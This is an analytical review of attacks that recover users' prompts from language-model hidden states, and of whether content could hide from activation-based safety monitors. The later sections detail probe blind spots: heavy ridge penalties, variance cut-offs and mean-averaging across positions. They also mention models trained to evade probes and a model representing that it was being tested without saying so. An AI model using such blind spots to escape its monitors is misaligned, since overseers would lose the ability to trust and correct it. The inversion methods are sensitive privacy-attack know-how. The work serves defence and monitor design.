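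Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives the Tikhonov formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In the example, using $\lambda = 0.01$ amounts to assuming that inputs are typically around 0.1. If they are around 1, the best $\lambda$ is 0.0001, and even then the second component keeps only half of its true value. Its typical error is about 0.71, compared with 1 for plain inversion.

For text, the attacker can use a much better prior than "close to zero", because each input must be the embedding of a real token. Suppose the only two candidates are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give outputs of (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). The noisy output, (1.01, 0.02), is about 55 times as probable under the first candidate as under the second. The attacker would usually choose correctly, even though Tikhonov regularization recovered almost nothing along the direction that separates the two candidates.

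An attacker can also weight the candidates by a language model's next-token probabilities. If the model gives both candidates the same probability, the first is favored by 55 to 1. If it gives the second 1,000 times the probability of the first, the second is favored by about 18 to 1, and the attacker gets a sentence that reads well but contains the wrong word. With more noise, the factor of 55 shrinks towards 1 and the language model's probabilities determine the choice.

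A trained inverter learns its prior from examples. Dong and colleagues trained the language model T5 on texts paired with their hidden states. They describe its task as finding the text $x$ that maximizes $p(h \mid x)\,p(x)$, where $h$ is the observed state and $p(x)$ is the prior. They conclude that the attacker's training texts should resemble the victim's prompts. An inverter trained on general instructions recovered long questions about mental health well, but produced nothing meaningful for long coding prompts.

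*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) reduced this dependence by also training on the victim's noisy states, without the texts behind them. Training hides parts of these states and teaches the inverter to give consistent answers despite the gaps. Replacing training texts from the victim's domain, film reviews, with Wikipedia sentences lowered recovery under one noise defence by 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for an older inverter trained only on labelled examples.

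Some of the text they recovered was fluent but wrong. In a test against ObfusLM, a defence that secretly relabels the vocabulary and blends the embeddings of similar tokens, they recovered 80% of the tokens in medical questions sent to Llama3-8B. But in one question, the recovered text changed the patient's pulse from 132 to 110, her blood pressure from 152/94 to 155/95, and her anxiety to depression. A reader would have no reason to doubt these details. An older attack that optimizes embeddings directly did much worse on the same question, but its output was so garbled that the errors were easy to notice.

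Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can't normally compare a reconstruction with the original. But an attacker with the model's weights could adapt Słowikowski and Majewski's check on the remaining error by running several fluent candidates through the model and keeping the one whose hidden states best fit the observed ones. This wouldn't work directly against ObfusLM, because the attacker doesn't know the secret relabelling.

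### Exact words and meaning

How much an attack recovers depends heavily on whether we count whole prompts, individual tokens or meaning. The table shows this for Llama-2-7B, where Dong and colleagues inverted clean states from 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Both methods adjust continuous embeddings until the model reproduces the observed states, then look up the nearest tokens. The bounded method also limits the size of each coordinate, which is a mild form of regularization.

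| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token-matching score | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6% | 88.2 | 94.2 |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1% | 87.9 | 95.7 |
| 8 | Bounded | 48.2% | 82.6 | 91.0 |
| 16 | Bounded | 31.7% | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| 24 | Bounded | 27.4% | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| 32 | Bounded | 4.0% | 56.0 | 81.3 |

At layer 8, the direct method matched more tokens than the bounded one but recovered far fewer whole prompts, because it added stray tokens to most of them. Deeper layers were generally harder to invert. Thomas and colleagues' forward search recovered almost every prompt from similar depths in Llama-3.1-8B, so this difficulty doesn't show that the deeper states had lost the text. Dong and colleagues blame the optimization. At layer 8, the direct method's gradients reached a magnitude of about $10^{12}$.

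Even very rare errors prevent exact recovery of many long prompts. On long coding prompts, the bounded method had a token-matching score of 98.9 for Qwen2.5 and recovered 12.9% of the prompts exactly. For a version of the model specialized in code, it scored 99.8 and recovered 64% exactly. Independent errors would produce roughly these results. If each token of a 200-token prompt has a 98.9% chance of being right, the whole prompt has an 11% chance. With a 99.8% chance per token, that rises to 67%.

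The similarity scores, which compare the embeddings of the original and recovered texts, need more caution. An older attack scored 44 out of 100 without recovering a single correct token, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the meaning survived. A recovered text can also score high despite a change that matters to the person who wrote the original. In one long prompt, the bounded method turned "friend" into "boyfriend", which has a very similar embedding.

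*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which attackers see only a model's written answers. These contain much less of the original wording than the model's hidden states do. An existing attack called Output2prompt reconstructed system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model, with an average similarity of 91, but recovered none of the 500 test prompts exactly. Dong and colleagues inverted hidden states from similar prompts and also recovered none exactly. Their similarity was 94, only slightly higher, but their token-matching score was 73 compared with Output2prompt's 50, a difference that the similarity score barely reflects.

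Whether approximate recovery is good enough depends on the purpose. The topic alone may be enough to learn which illness a user asked about, but recovering a password requires every character, and an auditor can't prove what a user wrote with a plausible paraphrase.

### What trained inverters recover without added noise

Trained inverters make many mistakes even on clean states. Given states from every position in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter recovered 61% of prompts exactly when the prompts averaged 26 tokens and resembled the inverter's training data. It recovered 13% in a collection averaging 89 tokens and none in one averaging 177. The longer prompts also came from different sources, so length alone may not explain the drop.

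Badger gave a trained decoder only the last-token state, again without added noise. The table shows the percentage of web-text tokens that the decoder recovered.

| Prompt length | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 5.3% | 5.6% |

At 512 tokens, these results are barely better than for an untrained model, and guessing common words could account for much of the score. Guessing is easier when the texts are less varied. The same kind of decoder, applied to BERT, recovered 40% of tokens in 16-token pieces of web text but 72% in mathematical text. A defender who keeps only the last-token state of a long prompt is therefore fairly safe without adding noise, unless the attacker has a list of candidate prompts.

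### Noise that ruins the model first

In split inference, the user's device could add noise to hide the prompt from the server. Dong and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using their T5 inverter and 100 long mental-health questions. They measured how much the noise hurt the model's performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the input embeddings had little effect on the exam score or the inversion accuracy. At 0.01, the exam score fell from 65% to below 40%, but inversion was almost as accurate as before. At 0.05 and above, the noise stopped the inverter but also reduced the exam score to the level of guessing. The exam score probably fell at a lower noise level than inversion accuracy because the inverter only has to tell tokens apart, whereas the model has to carry out a long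 computation on the altered states.

Randomly zeroing entries of the hidden state didn't offer a good compromise either. Once Dong and colleagues zeroed at least 70% of the entries, the exam score was close to guessing, but the recovered text still had a similarity above 70. That is only partial recovery, because reconstructions with a similarity of around 70 in their other experiments had token-matching scores between about 31 and 43.

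The result also depends on the attacker's method. When Dong and colleagues added noise directly to the hidden states, their optimization attack recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level. At a noise level that reduced the exam score only slightly, the trained inverter worked as well as it did without noise. A defender who tested only the optimization attack would wrongly conclude that the noise protected the prompts.

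Quantizing the model's weights gave no protection against inversion. The T5 inverter's token-matching score was 88.8 without quantization, 88.8 with 8-bit weights and 88.6 with 4-bit weights. The exam score fell only at 4 bits, from 65% to 62%. Dong and colleagues appear to have used the same inverter at all three precisions. If so, an inverter trained on the original model also worked on states from the quantized ones, which makes this a better test of noise than the SipIt experiments.

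### The same noise in two models

Huang and colleagues tested noise on states from the third block, after which the user's device sends the states to the server. They used nine defences, including DPNR, which rescales the states and adds noise of a fixed size. The table gives the results for medical questions. Answer quality is the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

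| | Llama3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an entry in the state | 0.366 | 0.084 |
| Average size of the noise | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Tokens recovered | 95.3% | 33.1% |
| Answer quality without the defence | 0.804 | 0.960 |
| Answer quality with the defence | 0.725 | 0.043 |

In Llama, the noise made the answers modestly worse but left almost the whole prompt readable. In Qwen, it hid about two thirds of the tokens but made the answers useless. Results on company emails were similar. The noise didn't protect private details better than ordinary words. Inversion recovered 95.4% of the tokens in Llama that Huang and colleagues marked as sensitive, such as names, diagnoses and measurements.

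The 33% for Qwen also isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could recover. A state in this model has 5,120 entries, so noise nearly as large as each entry can still be small compared with the distance between two whole states. If the states of two candidate tokens were a fifth of the state's length apart, that distance would be about 17 times the noise's standard deviation. By Bell's estimate, an attacker who could run the first three blocks on every candidate would then almost certainly recover an entire 50-token prompt. But the candidates' states may be much closer than that, since hidden states often have a large part in common.

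Rounding the states themselves would also add noise. The 8-bit quantizer in the earlier example has an average rounding error of about 0.1 on entries of around 0.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 5. That is not far below the level at which Huang and colleagues recovered 95% of Llama's tokens, and an attacker who knows the quantizer can reproduce the rounding. The 4-bit version could hide much more, but the model would have to compute with a state that is mostly zeros.

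### Removing the noise before inverting

Hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, while random noise spreads evenly over all directions. An attacker can use *principal component analysis*, or PCA, to find the directions in which clean states vary most and discard the rest. If the attacker keeps $K$ of $H$ directions, the expected squared length of the noise falls to $K/H$ of its original value, so keeping 384 of 768 directions halves it.

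PCA resembles truncated singular value decomposition, but it selects directions by how much real states vary along them, not by how strongly a layer shrinks them. It can also discard an unusual detail of a prompt along with the noise. In Huang and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, a small language model, PCA raised token recovery from 31.6% to 34.9% at the strongest of three noise levels and from 86.6% to 86.9% at the weakest. Keeping 256 directions worked slightly worse than keeping 384. Rescaling the noisy states to a standard size before inverting them helped more, raising recovery from 60.5% to 86.6% at the weakest noise level.

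PCA needs clean states, which the attacker can produce with a copy of the model. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only noisy vectors. It studies *text embeddings*, which search systems use to represent a whole text as a single vector. The target system adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ to each of the 768 entries, which moves the vector by about 0.28.

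The Vec2Text attack guesses the text, embeds its guess and uses the difference between that embedding and the victim's to improve the guess. If the system adds noise to both embeddings, the total noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap". An attacker can remove most of the noise in the guess's embedding by embedding the same guess repeatedly and averaging the results. Sixteen repetitions would reduce the total to about 0.29. The noise in the victim's embedding remains, because the attacker has only one copy of that embedding.

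To reduce that remaining noise, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network without showing it a single clean vector. They used *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula from statistics that estimates a denoiser's error from noisy data alone. For a denoiser $h$, a noisy vector $y$ and $d$ entries, the estimate is

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\operatorname{div} h(y) - d\sigma^2$$

The divergence, $\operatorname{div} h$, adds up how strongly each output entry responds to the matching input entry. This term penalizes a denoiser that simply passes the noise through. Suppose that the denoiser multiplies every entry by the same number $c$, so that its divergence is $cd$. The estimate is then smallest at

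$$c = 1 - \frac{d\sigma^2}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

If the clean vector has length 1, $d\sigma^2$ is 0.077 and the squared length of the noisy vector is about 1.077. So $c$ is about 0.93, which equals the Tikhonov factor for a singular value of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.077. The attacker can therefore choose the right amount of shrinkage without knowing the clean vector. A neural network can learn a more useful correction that shrinks some directions much more than others.

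Putting this denoiser in front of Vec2Text raised the BLEU score, which measures matching sequences of words, by about 154%, and raised two other measures of word overlap by 32 to 60%. These are relative gains, so they don't imply exact recovery. For example, a BLEU score that rose from 10 to 25 out of 100 would have improved by 150%. But the gains show that the failure of an attack designed for clean vectors is poor evidence that noise has removed the text.

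### When noise protects private text

According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), the original Vec2Text paper proposed adding a small amount of noise to text embeddings, which might stop inversion without spoiling search. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) says that search stays effective only if the noise is minimal. The two goals conflict because search relies on the distances between embeddings, and so does an attacker who compares a stolen vector with a list of candidate texts. If two texts have embeddings 0.2 apart, noise of 0.01 per entry would almost never lead that attacker to choose the wrong one. Noise of 0.1 per entry would do so about 16% of the time, but it would also make the search system confuse the same two texts.

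*Differential privacy* limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. In its strict form, an output can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as probable under one input as under another. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the noisy output can therefore multiply an attacker's odds by at most about 20. If all 128,000 tokens were equally likely beforehand, the attacker's chance of naming the right one would be at most 0.016%. If the context had already narrowed the choice to two equally likely tokens, the attacker could still reach 95% confidence. With $\varepsilon = 15$, the limit on the multiplier is about 3.3 million, which is enough to single out any token in the vocabulary.

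DPNR's $\varepsilon$ limits only what each entry of a state reveals, not what the whole vector reveals. If each of Llama's 4,096 entries has an $\varepsilon$ of 15, the worst-case total for one state is 61,440. This explains how a defence with a formal privacy parameter could still let Huang and colleagues recover 95% of the tokens. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, $\varepsilon$ was 5,000 for each entry, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

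Two of the defences that Huang and colleagues tested, CAPE and DP-Forward, add noise to the whole vector and were much harder to invert. At low $\varepsilon$, they could protect the text, and a model could still judge whether a film review was positive. But when the task was to find the names of people and places in news articles, both defences reduced the model's score to zero. For medical questions, DP-Forward at $\varepsilon = 15$ limited recovery to about 8% of tokens, but the model's answers had almost no overlap with the reference answers.

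The type of task probably explains the difference. A positive review usually contains several clues, so a classifier doesn't need any particular word. A model that has to find a name or answer a detailed question needs the specific tokens that the defender wants to hide. Noise is therefore a reasonable defence when the server needs only a coarse judgement about a text. For text generation, none of the noise settings that Dong and colleagues or Huang and colleagues tested gave both good answers and strong protection against inversion.

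Encrypted computation avoids this conflict because the server never receives a usable state, but it is slow. Huang and colleagues list four recent systems that take between 0.6 and 10 minutes to run BERT once on 128 tokens, and the fastest needs four data-centre GPUs. Dong and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a more immediate option. It keeps the states inside a protected area of the server's processor, so the model can use them without noise, but the user has to trust the hardware.

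## Could content hide from activation monitors in poorly conditioned directions?

Companies that run language models also read hidden states to detect misuse and unwanted behaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes *text monitors*, which are separate language models that read the monitored model's input and output, from *activation monitors*, which are probes that run on the hidden states the monitored model computes anyway. The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, which raises an alarm if a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is high enough.

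Probes are popular because they need very little computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. In December 2025, Anthropic ran such a probe alongside its live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checked every exchange and passed the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger text classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past it.

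Other uses of activation probes followed in 2026. With the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new Anthropic probes to detect cyber misuse and wrote that the company might block malicious traffic in real time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that its findings informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI runs activation classifiers for sensitive domains on two of its GPT-5.6 models. It also monitors its own internal use of models, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of that system, ahead of a model that reviews the text. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task.

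Transformer blocks shrink some directions severely, so harmful content lying along one of them could in principle be too faint for a probe to detect. Whether this matters depends on what the rest of the model does with that content.

### Before and after the monitored layer

A monitor in the middle of a model divides the computation into two maps. One leads from the prompt to the monitored states, and the other leads from those states through the remaining layers to the output. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for their Jacobians. If some content changes the model's input by a small amount $\delta$, then

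$$\text{change at the monitor} = J_1\delta, \qquad \text{change in the output} = J_2 J_1\delta$$

Content can hide from a monitor only if it changes the monitored activations a little and the output a lot. Suppose the early layers shrink a piece of content to a hundredth of its size before the monitor reads it. The content still reaches the output at full strength if the later layers magnify it a hundredfold, but it hardly affects the output if they leave it at that size.

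A direction that the later layers shrink is therefore a poor place to hide content. The late blocks that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama nearly erase some directions, so content in those directions at the middle of the model has little effect on the output. The early blocks also nearly erase some directions, and content in those is weak by the time it reaches a monitor in the middle. Later blocks would have to amplify that content for it to affect the output. Nobody seems to have compared the directions that early blocks shrink with those that late blocks magnify.

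A detector can recover any content that the later layers can recover, because both can read the same hidden states. In the extreme case, the detector could be a copy of the later layers with a probe at the end. If a monitor misses such content, the cause is its design, its training, or reading too few positions, and a better monitor of the same states could detect it.

### A probe that overlooks a clear signal

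Faint content isn't necessarily hard to detect, because detection depends on its size relative to the ordinary variation around it. Suppose a state has two independent directions, and harmful prompts shift the average by 0.5 along the first and by 0.03 along the second. Within each class of prompts, harmful or harmless, the variance is 1 along the first direction and 0.0001 along the second.

The first direction holds 99.99% of the variance, so the second looks negligible. But the standard deviation along the second is only 0.01, which makes the shift of 0.03 three standard deviations. The shift along the first direction is half a standard deviation. The best linear detector weights each direction by its shift divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 300. It separates the two classes by

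$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.04$$

standard deviations, and nearly all of that comes from the direction with almost no variance.

Researchers rarely train probes this way. A state has thousands of entries, and a probe with unlimited weights would fit accidents of its training examples. They often add a *ridge penalty* on large weights, which is Tikhonov regularization applied to a classifier. If $\delta_i$ is the shift along direction $i$ and $v_i$ is the variance, a penalty of $\lambda$ gives the weights

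$$w_i = \frac{\delta_i}{v_i + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the first weight barely changes, but the second falls from 300 to about 3, and the separation drops to about 0.68. The table shows how this affects a monitor that flags 1% of harmless prompts, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

| Detector | Separation in standard deviations | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.04 | 76% |
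| Penalty of 0.0001 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 1.88 | 33% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Difference of means | 0.50 | 3% |

The last row shows a common, simple probe that uses the shifts themselves as weights, without adjusting for variance. A very large ridge penalty leads to the same detector. Both probes can fail here even though the harmful prompts are easy to distinguish.

Rounding sets a limit that better weights can't overcome. If it adds independent noise with standard deviation $r$ along each direction, the best possible separation becomes

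$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1+r^2} + \frac{0.0009}{0.0001+r^2}}$$

This is 2.18 for $r = 0.01$ and 0.58 for $r = 0.1$. The detector with a penalty of 0.01 is the best one for noise of 0.1, so choosing that penalty amounts to treating the state as if it were that noisy.

Storing a state in bfloat16 usually adds much less noise. If the state has length 100 and 4,096 entries, one rounding adds noise of about 0.002 along any one direction, assuming the error spreads evenly. The separation would fall only from 3.04 to 2.96. The model's later layers receive the same rounded state, so they also lose any content that the rounding erases. Rounding can hide content from the monitor but not from the model only if the monitor reads a coarser copy of the state, such as an 8-bit log.

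### Could later layers respond to something so faint?

Attention can magnify a small difference. A later position compares its query with the keys of earlier positions, and the weight it gives each one depends exponentially on the resulting score. If the query multiplies the quiet direction by 100, a shift of 0.03 in that direction at an earlier position raises that position's score by 3 and gives it about 20 times as much weight relative to the others. The effect would be easier to detect after this step, because the later position's state would contain much more of the earlier position's contribution.

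In GPT-2, at least, the later layers don't seem to amplify quiet directions, where states vary little, unusually strongly on average. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) added noise equal to 1% of the state's length along each of 768 directions, ranging from the most to the least variable. The effect on the predicted next token was about the same in every direction, so the later layers don't suppress the quiet directions either. Because Salfati averaged the effect over many tokens, the result could hide a direction that matters a great deal in a few contexts.

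Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, also measured how strongly later layers respond to small changes, but used random directions. A random change mixes thousands of directions, so this test would miss a single direction with extreme amplification. In Gemma-2-2B, activation steering tended to be least effective at making a particular answer more likely in the layers where the model was most sensitive to random changes. A strong response to small changes therefore doesn't imply that faint content can produce a particular answer.

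A monitor may also miss information held at an earlier token's position if it reads only the last token's state or averages over positions, even though later positions can still retrieve that information through attention. If one of 1,000 tokens scores 10 and the others average 0, the mean score is 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. One of their remedies uses the highest score at any position instead of the average. In the example, the highest score is 10, which stands out. A token with a score of 3 would still be missed, because the highest of 1,000 random scores with a standard deviation of 1 is typically about 3.2. Poorly conditioned layers don't cause this failure, since the content is clearly visible at its own position.

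The remaining way to affect the prediction is through the length of the vector. Before predicting a token, the model normalizes the final state and multiplies it by an *output matrix*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A neuron can write along a direction that this matrix maps to nearly zero and still affect the prediction, because doing so can lengthen the vector, and normalization then shrinks its other components.

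Suppose the final state is (1, 0) and normalization divides it by its length. The output matrix then gives one token a score of four times the first number and the only other token a score of zero, so the first token has a probability of 98%. If a neuron adds 2 to the second number, the length rises to 2.24, the first token's score falls from 4 to 1.79 and its probability drops to 86%. The neuron has lowered the model's confidence without raising the other token's score.

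This works only for large additions. Adding 0.03 instead of 2 lengthens the state by just 0.045% and changes the probability by about 0.003 percentage points, because a component at right angles to the rest affects the length through its square. Content that has a noticeable effect through the vector's length is therefore large enough for a suitably trained probe to find, although a tool that reads states only through the output matrix would miss it.

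### What ordinary models keep in low-variance directions

Most of the variance in some models' hidden states lies along very few directions. Salfati found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after an early block. He then kept only the directions with the most variance in blocks 3 to 8 and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

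| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance matters, since losing it triples the perplexity. GPT-2 clearly depends on low-variance directions.

Salfati's measurements don't support his conclusion that importance is spread broadly across directions. He argues that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. If sensitivity is about the same everywhere and variance is concentrated in two directions, their product is also concentrated in those two. The perplexities suggest that the variance itself is misleading.

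Outliers probably explain much of this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 models and found the same collapse into a few directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The collapse coincided with a few enormous entries. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where the collapse didn't occur. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 1,000 and each of 1,500 others has a standard deviation of 1. The 1,500 together hold only 0.15% of the variance. In such a model, a low-variance direction may just be an ordinary one that nothing has shrunk.

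Despite the collapse, Li and Subramani's ridge-penalized linear probes identified a word's grammatical form in English, such as past tense or plural, with about 90 to 100% accuracy throughout the models. Accuracy at identifying the word's base form fell with depth. The base form may be harder to read from later layers, but there are also far more base forms than grammatical forms to choose from.

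Salfati also compared high-variance directions with those that best predict the final block's output. In the middle of Mistral 7B, the top 128 directions of each kind overlapped by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the two sets, random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%. So variance was a poor guide to what the final block would use. The low overlap doesn't show that predictive content avoids high-variance directions, or that it is concentrated in the lowest-variance ones.

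In other studies, probes have also found content outside the main directions of variation. *Fresh in memory* (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal if it learned something in an earlier or a later stage of fine-tuning. Activations for earlier and later material overlapped completely when plotted along the two directions with the most variance, yet a linear probe separated them. However, the top ten directions together held less than 30% of the variance, so a signal outside the top two need not be especially faint.

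Truth is a similar case. Researchers look for a direction that separates states for true statements from states for false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), that direction accounted for between 0.49% and 29% of the variance at one layer, depending on the task. Even 0.49% is a lot for one direction, since the average direction accounts for about 0.02% if the states have 4,096 entries.

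*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) seems to show that discarding low-variance directions is safe. Its probes distinguish rhetorical questions from ordinary ones. Reducing each state to its 64 highest-variance directions barely affected a difference-of-means probe, so the researchers applied the same reduction for other linear probes, partly because it made training more stable.

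But a difference-of-means probe is a bad test of what the cut removes. In the two-direction example, the probe separates the classes by about 0.50 standard deviations with or without the second direction, because it gives that direction almost no weight. Removing that direction reduces the best linear detector's separation from 3.04 to 0.50. The cut may have been harmless for rhetorical questions, but in a safety monitor it could cause the monitor to miss content that the layers did not hide.

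*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes a similar view of choosing directions by variance. It notes that much of the interesting information depends on context and that this method did worse than most alternatives in recent tests of concept detection.

### What reconstruction leaves out

Some monitors read the output of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of the hidden state itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and can often attach a meaning to them. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the state accurately, so leaving out a large component raises the training loss much more than leaving out a small one.

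A sparse autoencoder can reproduce almost all the variance in a model's activations and still lose much of the content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example from DINOv2, an image model in which a single direction held 96.2% of the variance. The autoencoder missed just 1.3% of the total variance, but 34.3% of the variance that the paper counts as content. These figures agree if content means everything outside the dominant direction and nearly all the error falls there, since 1.3 is about 34% of the remaining 3.8.

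Letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder reduced the content error only slightly, to 33.3%. Adding *registers*, extra tokens that can absorb outliers, cut the direction's share of the variance to about 4% and almost closed the gap between the total and content errors. The two errors have to be close when the dominant direction accounts for so little of the variance, so the narrower gap alone doesn't show that the autoencoder reproduced the content better.

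The language-model results are more encouraging, but they measure something different, which is how many features separately trained autoencoders share. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, where one direction held about 93 to 94% of the variance, the autoencoders shared only 8% of their top 50 features. Bypassing that direction raised the overlap to 92%. In the last block, where the strongest direction held 11% of the variance, the overlap was 96% without the bypass. Agreement makes the features more trustworthy, but two autoencoders could agree and still leave out the same faint content.

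Tools that describe hidden states in words may have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a state in ordinary language and another to rebuild the state from the description. If the training error is a squared distance, leaving out a shift of 0.03 adds 0.0009 to the error, while leaving out a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25. Training then does little to encourage descriptions of content that shifts the state only slightly.

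During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions nevertheless revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. This shows that some safety-relevant content is prominent enough to find, but not how much the descriptions omitted.

In each of these cases, the content missing from the reconstruction is still in the hidden state. A probe that reads the hidden state directly can use it, so the loss affects only monitors that rely on the reconstruction.

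### Content that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

In many known mismatches between hidden states and outputs, a probe can easily read content that has little influence on the answer, which is the opposite of content hiding from a monitor. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models a prompt that assigned one word to a first key and another word to a second, with filler text in between, and then asked for the first word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

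*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) showed pictures to models that process both images and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states could also identify properties that the question didn't mention, such as an object's material and the background colours, with nearly perfect accuracy. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained much less of this extra information, but including more of the model's highest token scores made more of it readable.

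Such content is more likely to cause false alarms in a safety monitor than missed detections. A model that refuses a dangerous request still has to represent the request's subject, so a probe trained to recognize that subject may flag the model's harmless answer.

Billa's experiments come closer to an example of hidden content. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to a state from the middle of the model to see which token scores highest. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the logit lens recovered none of the right answers from the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B, but a trained nonlinear probe recovered 91% of them at layer 5. The full model answered 78% of these prompts correctly, so its later layers converted information that the logit lens missed into the right token.

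Someone who monitored the middle layers only through the output matrix would therefore miss content that the model later uses. This evidence is not conclusive, because a nonlinear probe can compute part of the answer itself. Given a state that represents three weekdays, it could learn to produce the fourth before the model has computed it. The trained probe's success also shows that the failure was specific to the logit lens, which was not trained for the task.

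None of these studies directly tests whether content in poorly conditioned directions escapes an activation monitor. Salfati and Billa measured how later computation responds to changes, and the probing studies measured what a detector can pick up. A direct test would have to measure both for the same content and show that a working monitor misses it at a strength that still changes the model's behavior. On the existing evidence, such blind spots are plausible for probes with strong penalties or variance cut-offs, but there is little reason to think they are common in probes trained well on raw states.

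It also concerns only passive blind spots, where a monitor happens to give too little weight to something the model represents during ordinary work. Training can teach a model to evade some probes, and a probe's results on ordinary models are a poor guide to how well it would work on a model trained that way.

### Making probes more sensitive

The easiest remedy is to rescale the directions before training the probe. In the two-direction example, dividing each direction by its standard deviation gives shifts of 0.5 and 3 and variances of 1. A ridge penalty of 0.01 then reduces both weights by 1%, so the separation stays at 3.04.

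Rescaling each entry of a state separately may not be enough, because a quiet direction can be a combination of entries that each vary a lot. If two entries both have a standard deviation of 1 but are always nearly equal, their difference is a quiet direction, and rescaling each entry separately leaves it quiet. The developer has to find such combinations first, for example with principal component analysis, and then rescale them. A variance cut-off uses the same analysis but discards the quiet directions instead of rescaling them.

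Full rescaling also enlarges directions that contain only rounding noise, so it needs a floor. The measured noise level is a natural choice. Having enough training examples is just as important. With only a few hundred labelled prompts and 4,096 directions, some quiet directions will separate the training examples by chance, and rescaling makes it easier for the probe to rely on them.

Reading several layers helps if later layers amplify signals that were faint in earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues' probes read a single middle layer of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes that read different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information about weapons. The probe that read every layer did best, missing about 1.4% of attacks.

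That result doesn't show that faint content was the reason, because more layers also give the probe more chances to average out noise. Rescaling also matters because hidden states grow in magnitude with depth. Without it, a ridge penalty falls most heavily on the early layers, whose small entries need large weights.

A text monitor can cover some of a probe's remaining blind spots, because content that changes the model's answer eventually shows up in what it writes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. Text monitors also have blind spots, and some attackers got past earlier text classifiers by having the model replace chemical names with harmless words.

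Developers could also measure what their monitors cannot detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". For a probe, one such limit is the smallest shift along a given direction that it reliably detects. A developer can measure this by adding shifts of increasing size along that direction to recorded states and counting how many the probe flags at each size.

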